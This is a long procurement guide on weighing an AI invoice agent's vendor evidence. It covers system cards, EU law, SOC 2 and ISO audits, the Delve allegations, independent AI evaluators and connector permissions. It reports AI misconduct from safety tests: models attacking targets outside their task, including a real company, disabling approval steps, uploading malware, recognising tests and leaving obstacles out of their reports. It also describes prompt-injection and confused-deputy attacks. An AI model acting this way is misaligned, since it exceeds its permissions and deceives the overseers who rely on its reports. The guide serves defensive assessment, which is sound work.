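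Demonstrations are weaker evidence still, because the presenter chooses the case. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it said the model had cut a search for a cat-sitter from 30 minutes to 5 minutes 27 seconds and a job search from 5 hours to 2 minutes 51 seconds, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches new Astra model amid growing scrutiny over agents' safety*. These single examples measure speed, but they don't show whether the cat-sitter was good or how often the model finds a bad one. In an invoice demonstration, too, the vendor chooses the case unless the buyer supplies the invoices.

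### Questionnaires and references

A security questionnaire works well for facts the vendor knows, such as where it stores data, how long it keeps logs, which subcontractors it uses and whether anyone trains models on customers' invoices. It is a poor way to assess performance. A vendor can honestly answer yes to "Do you test for prompt injection?" even if it only tried five hostile emails two years ago.

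A better question would be: "When did you last send the current version emails that asked for a change of bank details, how many did you send, and how many succeeded?" The answer should include a date, a version and a failure rate, so an evasive reply is easy to spot. An engineer should answer it, since a salesperson may not know. The company can write the answer into the contract, so that the vendor faces consequences if it is false.

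The vendor chooses its customer references, so a customer who left is unlikely to be on the list. A satisfied customer may use an older version, give the agent read-only access, or have clerks who correct its mistakes. A customer who reports no fraud in six months may have received no forged notices, or may not have discovered any fraud yet. The company should ask each reference what permissions the agent has, how many errors staff found last month, and how they looked for them. It could also ask the vendor for a reference from a customer who reduced the agent's permissions.

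### What EU law requires model makers to pass on

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build those models into their own AI systems. Some open-source models are exempt. The documentation must help those companies understand what the model can and cannot do. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy, its release date, the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, the technical means for integrating it, and information about the training data.

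In the invoice case, the laboratory would have to give the vendor this documentation. The company has no direct claim to it but can ask the vendor for a copy or a summary. The items listed in Annex XII mostly help a vendor connect a model correctly. The list does not require failure rates on particular tasks or figures for prompt injection, and the law also protects trade secrets. A vendor could therefore have everything the law entitles it to and still not know how often the model follows instructions in a hostile email.

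Makers of the most powerful models have further duties, but much of what they produce goes to the regulator. They can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to send the EU's AI Office a safety framework that sets out how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' published frameworks on 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The criteria are demanding for such a young industry, and the scores cover written commitments, not actual practice.

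Most of the frameworks for catastrophic risk use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company has kept its word. The same problem can affect any vendor's promises, such as "We may notify customers of model changes where appropriate." "We will notify customers 30 days before changing the model" is more useful because customers can tell whether the vendor has broken it.

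### How much vendors publish

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, gives the best available picture of what agent developers disclose. The researchers chose 30 agents from 95 candidates. All 30 are general-purpose and substantially autonomous, and each is either widely used or made by an important developer. Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, using public information and correspondence with developers, with a cutoff of 31 December 2025. At least one other researcher reviewed each entry.

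Only 4 of the 30 agents had their own system card. Twenty-five had no published internal safety results, and 23 had no information about third-party testing. Nine had published capability benchmarks, often without corresponding safety results. Of the 240 entries about safety, 135 had no public information.

These numbers measure what developers have published. The Index did not test the agents, and its "none found" means the researchers found nothing public, so a developer may have run tests and kept the results private. The figures are almost a year old, and some developers have published more since, as OpenAI did about its dots agents. An earlier edition covered 2024, but the researchers have changed the selection criteria and the fields so much that comparing the two counts would show little about progress.

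The invoice agent would not have qualified for the Index, because it does a single job. Its vendor is also much smaller than most of the developers covered, and may not have the staff to run extensive tests or a public that expects to see the results. The only system card in the folder may well be the one for the laboratory's model.

### Why good model results may not carry over

The model's system card does not cover the instructions and tools that the vendor adds, and either can change the result. For example, a connector might strip the layout from an invoice before passing it to the model, so that a subtotal looks like the amount due. The laboratory's score for reading documents would not reflect this error.

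Instructions can have large effects too. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra worked on very difficult hacking exercises and never attacked two services that OpenAI had planted outside the assigned task. The card also reports a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an internet connection seemed to be open by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The second test suggests that whether the model stays within its task depends on how clearly the instructions set the limits, and that even a clear prohibition sometimes fails. A buyer who saw only the first test might miss this. An instruction not to release money is therefore useful for the invoice agent, but it is better to give the agent a login that cannot release money.

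#### Averages and rare failures

A model can have a high average score and still be unreliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Some drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with errors at random, will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴).

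The exam was built from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, and it tested single answers without tools, so it does not predict errors on invoices. But 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which should concern anyone whose suppliers send scanned documents. Among 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the share of question groups on which a model could succeed at least once was between 98.5% and 100%, but the share on which it succeeded consistently ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. A product built on one of the less consistent models could perform perfectly in a demonstration and still fail often in daily use.

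Averages are even less informative when someone is trying to cause a failure, because an attacker can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. In OpenAI's automated tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of prompt-injection attempts hidden in outside material. In a separate test with 1,810 attacks collected by the security company Gray Swan, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%. The two tests used different attacks, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the second better reflects the risk from an attacker who can keep sending emails. Even at the first test's failure rate of 0.21%, an attacker who sent 1,000 emails would have an 88% chance of at least one success if each attempt were independent. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists one wording will often resist similar ones, but the attacker can also change the wording.

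Rare failures can be the most serious. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's past coding tasks with simulated tools, and its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses (0.063%) as behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one, a user had asked for a helper that would run hourly to fix failing code checks. Astra gave the helper access to every available action and turned off approval for individual actions. OpenAI warns that these results do not directly measure safety outside the company, but buyers can still use the example to decide what kind of failure to ask a vendor about.

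#### Models that detect a test

Some models recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. Researchers at OpenAI write that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed signs of this awareness 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found signs of it in 41.1% of its Astra samples at high reasoning effort and 50.6% at the maximum. Given these rates and its short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

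OpenAI reports in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the blogger thezvi, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. An invoice agent that left out obstacles might propose a payment without mentioning that it had failed to open the matching order.

Some good results are still informative when a model suspects it is being tested. Suspicion may make the model more careful than usual, but OpenAI points out that it may also make the model more careless, because it thinks nothing is at stake. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model voiced suspicion, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than its predecessor, so test awareness probably does not explain the whole improvement. However, this check misses unstated suspicion. A buyer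 should ask how realistic the vendor's test material was. An email from "Test Supplier Ltd" with the account number 12345678 makes the test obvious. For its own tests, the buyer can use old invoices from real suppliers, which are much less likely to reveal that the model is being tested.

### What vendors withhold, and what to ask for instead

Vendors have some good reasons to withhold detail. A list of the hostile emails that worked would help fraudsters. Test questions lose their value if developers can train models on them, which is one reason to publish only a sample. Kelly and colleagues released only about a fifth of theirs. The instructions and filters around the model may be most of what a small vendor owns, and a competitor could copy them if the vendor published them. The vendor may also have promised confidentiality to the laboratory or to the customers whose invoices it used for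 testing.

These reasons justify keeping the attacks, the test questions and the product's instructions secret, but they rarely justify withholding the results. OpenAI, for example, published Astra's 8.5% failure rate against Gray Swan's attacks without publishing the attacks themselves. If a vendor will not disclose how many of its tests failed, even in confidence, it should explain how disclosing the number could cause harm.

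The invoice company can therefore ask for a signed page that answers the six questions for each important claim and gives the number of attempts, the number of failures, and the types of failure, without the wording of the attacks. If the vendor has a fuller report, someone from the company could read it under a confidentiality agreement, or on a shared screen if the vendor does not want to send a copy. The vendor could also provide a test account, which protects its secrets because the company sees only the inputs and outputs.

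Some of what the company needs belongs in the contract. APRA found little evidence that the large institutions it examined had specific terms on audit rights, model updates, incident notification or changes to data handling. A small customer may not get all of these, but it has the most leverage before it signs. Advance notice of model changes is probably the most valuable for the effort of getting it, because without it the company cannot know whether its earlier evidence still applies.

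A vendor's refusal to share evidence for a claim leaves the claim unsupported, but it does not prove that the product is bad. The company should look for the evidence elsewhere or give the agent less authority.

### What the folder supports

Suppose the vendor answers the six questions well. The 99% figure refers to whole typed invoices and comes from the current version of the agent, which the vendor's staff tested on invoices they had not used to tune it. The next table shows how far the documents would then support claims about the agent.

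| Claim | What the documents support | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| It reads typed invoices accurately | Good provisional support | Accuracy on this company's suppliers and formats |
| It passes handwritten invoices to an employee | The product has this function | Whether it recognises all of them |
| It proposes the right payments | Partial support, since reading is only one step | Whether it matches orders correctly and spots duplicates |
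| It admits when it could not complete a check | Some evidence about the model, if the system card covers it | How the vendor's product reports problems |
| It releases no money without approval | The product has an approval setting | Whether the agent's login can release money anyway |
| It will not change bank details because of a forged email | Almost none | Nearly everything that matters |
| The vendor protects the company's data | A description of its measures | Whether they work, which an accountant's SOC 2 report may partly address |

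The laboratory's figures on prompt injection mostly do not cover the forged email. A forged notice of new bank details may contain no hidden instruction and look like an ordinary business request. If updating supplier records is part of the agent's job, a model that resisted every injection in the laboratory's tests could still be deceived into making the change. The relevant test is whether the agent confirms the notice through a channel the fraudster does not control, such as a call to a phone number already on file.

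Unfavourable results in the folder deserve more weight than favourable ones, because a vendor has little reason to invent them. If the laboratory reports that its model made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of difficult tests even with a confirmation policy, the company has enough reason to withhold bank credentials for now. The favourable results justify a trial in which the agent can read invoices but not change anything, and an employee checks its figures against the originals.

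## Certificates and outside audits

Almost everything in the vendor's folder so far comes from the vendor or from the laboratory whose model it uses. Suppose the invoice company asks whether any outsider has checked the vendor, and the vendor adds two documents. One is a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on the vendor's security and related controls. The other is a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The outside auditors saw records that the company will never see. But buyers often ask only whether a vendor "has SOC 2", and they learn very little from a yes.

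### Reading a SOC 2 report

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria for SOC 2 reports, but the vendor decides most of what its report covers. It chooses the system, writes the system description, and picks from five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is required. The vendor also designs its own controls, and the auditor judges whether they satisfy the criteria. The invoice company should therefore read the system description first. If the vendor sold ordinary invoicing software before it built the agent, the report may cover only the older product.

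Processing integrity concerns whether a system processes data completely, accurately and with authorisation. It is the category closest to what the company wants to know, and many vendors leave it out. Even a report that includes it covers the vendor's controls, such as a rule that engineers run accuracy tests before each release, and not how well the agent reads this company's invoices.

In a Type I report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on a single date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually between three and twelve months. Suppose the vendor requires a second engineer to approve every change to the agent's instructions. For a Type I report, the auditor would confirm that this rule existed on 30 June. For a Type II report, the auditor would also check a sample of changes from the preceding months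 for the second approval. A young vendor may have only a Type I report because its controls have not run for long enough, in which case the company can ask when a Type II report will follow.

Suppose the invoice vendor's report is Type II and covers the first half of 2026. The auditor sampled 25 changes and found that 2 had no second approval. Auditors call such a finding an exception, and they can still give a clean opinion if they think the vendor met the criteria overall, so a buyer who reads only the opinion will miss it. If the vendor made 300 changes in those six months, a failure rate of 8% would mean about 24 lacked a second approval. Any of them could have altered how the agent treats a notice of new bank details. The company should ask what the two changes did and what the vendor has done since. The vendor's written reply may appear at the back of the report, but the auditor's opinion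 normally doesn't cover it.

A sample without exceptions is limited evidence that a control works. If one change in ten had skipped the second approval, a sample of 25 would still have contained no exceptions about 7% of the time (0.9²⁵). Some controls may also never have had to operate during the audit period. If the vendor had no security incident in that time, the auditor could not test how it responds to one.

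The report may also leave out the controls of the vendor's subcontractors. Under the "carve-out" method, the vendor names its subcontractors but excludes their controls, whereas under the "inclusive" method the auditor examines those controls too. Carve-outs are much more common, since a large laboratory has little reason to open its records to a small customer's auditor. A clean report on the invoice vendor could therefore exclude the computers on which the model processes the invoices.

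SOC 2 reports also list "complementary user entity controls", which are measures the auditor assumed each customer would take. For the invoice agent, these might include giving it narrow permissions, removing the accounts of employees who leave, and reviewing its activity log. The auditor's conclusions depend on these measures, so they do not hold for a company that gives the agent an administrator's login. The company should assign each item on the list to a named person.

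Finally, the audit period ended on 30 June, and it is now December. Vendors often fill such a gap with a letter stating that nothing material has changed. The vendor writes this letter itself, so it deserves no more weight than the rest of the folder. The letter can also mislead even if it is true. A vendor that switched to a cheaper model in September may correctly think its security controls are unaffected, even though the agent now misreads twice as many invoices.

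### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews an organisation uses to govern its AI. The organisation decides which part of its business the system covers. It assesses the risks, compares its controls with a list in the standard, and explains any omissions in a "statement of applicability". A certification body then reviews the paperwork and checks whether staff follow it. Certificates usually last three years, with a smaller audit every year.

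A certificate is a good sign at a small vendor, where the handling of AI risks might otherwise depend on one engineer's memory. But the standard sets no maximum error rate for any product. A vendor could record that its agent misreads one invoice in twenty, assign the problem to a manager, formally accept the risk, and keep its certificate. The company should ask for the statement of applicability and check the certificate's scope, because a certificate for "use of AI in customer support" would not cover the development of an invoice agent.

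### Where an agent's decisions fall

The company could not learn from either document how the agent handles a forged notice of new bank details. Suppose the agent accepts one and sends the next payment to a fraudster. The vendor's encryption worked, only authorised staff had access, two engineers had approved every change, the log of the payment is complete, and the vendor's list of AI risks includes fraud. Every control operated as described, and neither auditor had any reason to send the agent a forged notice.

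The SOC 2 report is relevant to another way the company could lose the same money, which is a break-in at the vendor. If the agent is to release money, the vendor's computers may hold credentials for the company's bank account, and a criminal who broke in could use them without fooling the agent. During a read-only trial, the same break-in would expose the finance mailbox but could not move money. Evidence about the vendor's security therefore matters more as the agent's authority grows, although it can't by itself justify the extra authority.

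### The Delve allegations

All this assumes that an auditor did the work. Delve, an American start-up, sells software that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and similar certificates. According to Boulay's *Delve Allegations Raise Concerns for Automated Compliance*, an anonymous whistleblower published a detailed accusation against the company on 18 March 2026. The whistleblower writes as DeepDelver and claims to work for a former Delve client.

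In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) alleges that the start-up Delve drafted auditors' test procedures, conclusions and final reports before any independent review, and that audit firms then signed them. Delve also allegedly gave clients ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place. DeepDelver says that Delve's software offered DeepDelver's own company a public "trust page" listing security measures it did not have, before the company had done any work. The allegations draw on audit reports made accessible by a leaked spreadsheet. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* reports that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical. If the allegations are true, Delve both prepared the evidence and wrote the audit conclusions about it, which the accounting profession's independence rules forbid.

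Delve denies the allegations. It says that it does not issue reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the opinions, and that the evidence it allegedly pre-filled consists of standard templates, according to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). Delve also attributes the similarity between reports to templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. DeepDelver claims that two audit firms, Accorp and Gradient, handled more than 99% of Delve's clients over six months. Accorp has denied any affiliation with Delve, according to Development Corporate.

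Most of what is known about later events concerns the commercial damage to Delve. Inc. names Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x among the clients that said they were moving to rival platforms. Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed it from its directory, and Delve's chief operating officer wrote that the two had "parted ways", according to TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve*. These departures show that Delve's partners no longer wanted the association, but they do not prove that anyone fabricated evidence. By about the middle of 2026, neither the AICPA nor any American regulator had taken formal action, according to Analytics Drift, so the central claims remain allegations.

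The near-identical reports are weaker evidence than they first appear. All SOC 2 auditors work from the same criteria, and firms reuse their own wording, so Delve's explanation could account for much of the shared text. It would not account for conclusions written before the client had supplied any evidence, which is the more serious accusation. The dates on the draft reports and the evidence files would help settle that accusation.

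DeepDelver also admits that the author's company knew the template policies were inaccurate and adopted them anyway, because it had no time to rewrite them and wanted to be finished. A vendor that needs a report to close sales has little reason to complain about an easy audit. Those who later rely on the report, such as the invoice company, had no part in choosing the auditor.

### Checking a report and its auditor

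Whether or not DeepDelver's claims about Delve are true, a buyer needs only an afternoon to check for most of the problems they describe. The buyer should ignore badges and trust pages and ask for the full audit report, which vendors normally share under a confidentiality agreement. It should then ask the audit firm whether it issued the report, using contact details from a public register of licensed accountants, not those printed on the report. This is the same precaution as phoning a supplier on a known number before accepting new bank details.

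| What to check | What should raise doubts |
|---|---|
| The audit firm | It has no licence, or it cannot show a recent review of its work by other accountants |
| The system description | It would fit any software company and does not mention the agent or the hosted model |
| The tests | The auditor read policies but sampled no actual events |
| The dates | The auditor signed before the vendor could have gathered the evidence |
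| The auditor's record | It has never reported an exception for any client |
| The introduction | The company that prepared the vendor's evidence also chose the auditor |

A long record of audits without a single failure is more suspicious than one clean report. DeepDelver recalls Delve promising that no client had ever failed an audit and that auditors had never flagged a problem with its process. Delve apparently meant this to reassure customers who wanted to pass. It should worry anyone who has to rely on the report, because a pass provides no information about a client if the auditor passes every client.

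A low price can also be a warning sign. According to DeepDelver, Delve first asked $15,000 for SOC 2, then lowered the price to $6,000 and added a second security certification and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system. Even if the full $6,000 went to the penetration test, it would cover only $30 an hour. Buyers seldom learn what a vendor paid, but they can ask who did the work and how many hours it took.

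It also helps to ask about one event in the report. If the vendor supposedly practised restoring its data from backups in March, someone should be able to say who took part and what went wrong. Real exercises tend to leave traces, such as an email to a colleague or a fault that somebody had to fix.

### Four levels of assurance

Outsiders could also audit the safety of the AI itself. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose such audits for developers of the most capable models. Auditors would verify a developer's claims about safety and security using non-public information, such as model internals, training processes, governance records and staff interviews. They would look at misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. Because audits differ in how much confidence they justify, the authors define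 four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Access and reliance on the company | What the findings can support | Current status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides | Conclusions mainly about a particular system | The best of current practice, recommended as a baseline |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Conclusions about risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
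| AAL-3 | The auditor takes still less for granted and examines the full range of systems and processes | Greater confidence about the company as a whole | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough access to detect a company that is trying to deceive the auditor | The auditor can rule out significant deception | Not yet feasible |

The time required also rises, from an audit of limited length at the lowest level to continuous verification at the highest. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free of commercial and political influence at every level. They also recommend that a finding lapse automatically once its main assumptions no longer hold.

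The table implies that no audit available today can rule out that a developer has deceived its auditor. This is a serious limitation, but most buyers can accept it, as they do with financial audits. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies and would benefit from more demand for audits, which is a reason to treat its recommendations with some care. The distinction between the levels is still useful, because a buyer can ask of any outside review how much the reviewer had to take on trust.

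Recent reviews have varied widely in this respect. After a security incident in July 2026 involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, two researchers from METR and one from another organisation investigated at OpenAI's offices. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. By contrast, Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* reports that METR's study of how fast Anthropic's models are improving drew on about 11 weeks of internal data and on interviews with employees.

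The invoice company can expect, at most, a review of this kind for the laboratory's model. A small vendor is unlikely to receive an AAL-2 audit. If the company wants an outsider to test the invoice agent with its own permissions, it will probably have to commission the test.

### Who pays, and who controls access

In a SOC 2 audit, the vendor chooses and pays the auditor. An accounting firm that finds many faults may lose clients to a more lenient competitor, while the people harmed by a lenient report are not its clients. Professional standards, licensing and fear of disgrace discourage leniency, and many auditors do careful work. But a buyer who sees only the finished report can't easily tell whether the auditor was lenient.

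Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards for AI audits. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships with the companies they audit. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a company to shop for a favourable auditor. People who move between the industry and audit firms would have to wait before starting their new jobs. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" could withdraw accreditation from firms that do poor work. Its model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of companies listed in the United States.

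Disclosure is the easiest of these measures, but it only warns readers about the incentive without removing it. The paper also calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. If companies paid into a common fund and an outside body assigned the auditors, that would address the incentive directly, because an auditor would no longer lose its next contract over a harsh finding. Someone would also need the power to make companies take part.

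An evaluator that charges no fee can still depend on the company it evaluates. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but Chan and Huamani note that AI companies give it access to their models and free usage. An evaluator that angers a company could lose both. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires, among other things, that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate. This limits financial dependence, but the company still decides which evaluators get access.

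The right to publish may matter as much as the fee. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish the results. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier. Since October 2026, six of its staff have had company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can remove only limited categories of information, such as customer data, from METR's reports, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

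OpenAI announced its own arrangements with four outside assessors in November. Mother Jones objects that, in many cases, OpenAI approves the members of the assessment teams and can choose which employees they speak to. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, as the article discloses, so the magazine has a conflict of interest too. But some of its objections are based on the assessors' own announcements. Apollo Research, which will work inside OpenAI for four months, states that OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Four months is long for such a review, but an assessor who meets only selected employees could still miss an employee who has concerns.

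Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation at OpenAI, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. This remedy depends less on anyone's finances. Outsiders could form their own view and notice when a company has hired an overly friendly evaluator. She concedes that disclosure can't be complete, since companies have secrets to protect, and that METR did not publish the prompts it used in its own investigation. The remedy also needs competent readers. A company with 4,000 invoices a month may not have any, but it would benefit if other people checked the evidence and published their objections.

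### Agreeing with a conclusion and rejecting the evidence

An outside reviewer can agree with a company's conclusion and still find its argument weak. In its *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, was low as of July. It argued, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the possible harm.

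In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

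The difference matters because a good safeguard might still work on the next model, but that model is meant to overcome the current one's limited capabilities. Someone who remembered only that METR had agreed with Anthropic might apply the conclusion to a stronger model, even though the main reason for it, limited capabilities, no longer holds.

METR's review was "relatively lightweight" and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. It removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes that did not affect its conclusions. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting such criticism appear. But when a company can veto reviews, the published ones may be more favourable than the full set reviewers wrote.

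METR had made a similar distinction before. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February edition, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk from models that automate research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the August edition, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a finding that a summary reporting only the agreement would have omitted.

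Suppose the invoice company receives a similar review, in which an outside tester examines the agent during the read-only trial and reports that it is very unlikely to send money to a fraudster. If the tester's reason is that the agent has no bank credentials and cannot edit supplier records, the finding is correct but will stop being true once the company grants either permission. If the reason is that the agent refused 500 realistic forged notices, much more of the finding would still hold after that change. The company should copy both the conclusion and the reason into its authorisation record, and note which change would invalidate the conclusion.

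## Checking connectors, credentials and suppliers' suppliers

The invoice agent cannot send money to a fraudster if it has no bank credentials and no way to edit supplier records, but someone has to check that it really has neither. The vendor doesn't know which logins the company has issued, and its SOC 2 report may exclude the subcontractors whose software handles the invoices. The company therefore needs its own inventory of everything that links the agent to its data and money. It can compile one in five steps:

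1. List every connector, credential, data source and subcontractor.
2. Find out who publishes each one and who can update it.
3. Compare the permissions each one has with those it needs.
4. Check what each one can send back to the model.
5. Confirm that the company can cut off access and trace what the agent did.

### Listing every connection

The best place to start is the administrator page of each system the agent uses. Email, accounting and banking services usually show there which outside applications have access and what each may do. The vendor's diagram shows only the connections the vendor intended, but the administrator page may also reveal one left over from the sales demonstration or a plugin that an employee added to save time.

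Many of these connections use an access token. When an employee clicks "Allow" to link the agent to the mailbox, the email service gives the vendor a token, a long string of characters that the vendor's software presents each time it reads mail. Anyone who holds the token can get in, usually without a password or a code from the employee's phone, and changing the password may not cancel it. The inventory should record each token, where the vendor stores it and when it expires.

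The list should include data sources, even those the agent only reads, because any of them could contain planted instructions. It should also include any subcontractor, however far down the supply chain, that can see the company's data or use its credentials. For example, if the vendor sends scanned invoices to a text-recognition service, the company should ask about that service and anyone it passes the scans to. The company can usually ignore suppliers without such access, such as the firm that cleans the vendor's offices.

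Even specialists can miss a connection. In some of Anthropic's 2026 safety tests, the prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* reports that neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm that ran the environment, knew about the connection until extra monitoring revealed it. The invoice company should ask its vendor to try something the agent supposedly cannot do, such as opening an outside web page, and show that it fails.

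### Publishers and updates

A connector acts with whatever access the company gives it, so the company needs to know who wrote it and who can change it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn about "squatting", in which attackers publish malicious tools or agents under names that match or resemble legitimate ones. An employee who searches a marketplace for the accounting system's connector might install an attacker's imitation. It is safer to follow a link from the accounting system vendor's website and record the publisher's exact identity.

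Names can mislead agents. One of Anthropic's tests gave a fictional target the name of a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company. According to GovTech, the model obtained credentials, reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data, and continued after recognising that the system was real. An integration should therefore identify the systems it may use by address or account number and block all others.

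In another of these tests, the model Mythos 5 uploaded malware to a public download platform. The file stayed there for about an hour, and 15 systems downloaded it. At least one of them belonged to a cybersecurity company that routinely analyses such files, so there were probably fewer than 15 unsuspecting victims.

A harmful update to a connector is harder to avoid than a lookalike, because the name and publisher are both correct. An attacker may have taken over the publisher's account, or the publisher may have sold the product to someone less careful. A review of last month's version offers no protection if the connector has since updated itself.

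The agencies advise organisations to restrict agents to an approved list of tools and versions, check those versions regularly, and keep components up to date. Restricting versions can conflict with staying up to date, because a company that delays new versions also delays fixes for known flaws. A reasonable compromise is to wait a few days before installing routine updates and to let a named person approve urgent security fixes sooner. That wait would have avoided the file that was online for an hour, but it would not help against malicious code that nobody notices for months.

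Some tools and agents load further packages while they run, so an approved version number does not cover all the code they run. The company should ask the vendor whether its connectors do this. It can also request a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a product. If attackers are reported to have compromised a package, the vendor can search the list and say within minutes whether the product contains it. The list does not prove that the components are safe.

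Such a compromise can pass through several suppliers. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces one incident from Anthropic back to Mercor, which handles data for AI developers, and then to LiteLLM, which makes a software package for AI applications. A customer that checked only Mercor's security would have missed the weakness at LiteLLM. The article also mentions an allegation, the least certain part of its account, that fake security credentials from Delve, the compliance start-up, led to the breach at LiteLLM. A fake certificate does not let an attacker in, but it could keep customers from noticing poor security.

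### Permissions granted and permissions needed

For each credential, the company should write down what the agent needs to do and compare this with what the credential allows. The agencies give the example of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person using it. The invoice agent would have the same problem if its token gave access to every mailbox in the finance department when invoices arrive in only one.

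Agents often get excess permissions because granting them is convenient. If the finance manager links the agent through her own account, the agent can do everything she can, and the logs record its actions as hers. The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and keys. This also limits the damage from a theft, since a thief who steals a key shared by five agents can impersonate all five.

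The list should also state who can cause the agent to use each permission. If the agent is allowed to change bank details in response to an email, anyone who knows the company's invoice email address can request a change, and the company depends on the agent to refuse dishonest requests. A list of only the agent's own permissions would not reveal this risk, which is known as the confused-deputy problem.

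An employee may also exploit the agent. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation lets an agent write to any file on its devices so it can install software updates. An insider without IT privileges asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its own permissions allow it to delete the logs. The invoice agent could similarly edit a supplier's record for an employee who isn't allowed to change it. To prevent this, the accounting system would have to check the rights of the person asking as well as those of the agent.

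The timing of permission checks also matters. In another scenario, an organisation adds an outside scheduling component to a customer-support agent and gives it broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises the component, and the agent keeps relying on the permissions it stored earlier. The attacker can then use account functions that should need a fresh check each time, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The invoice vendor should be able to say whether its product checks permissions at every action or only when the agent starts.

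The agencies' procurement scenario combines several of these faults, and other agents had also come to trust the procurement agent's output. The attacker needed only a minor tool to gain the power to approve payments, so a reviewer should rate a connector by the most harmful thing the agent could do if that connector misled it. Even a currency converter can do harm, because the invoice agent will propose incorrect payments if the converter gives it false exchange rates.

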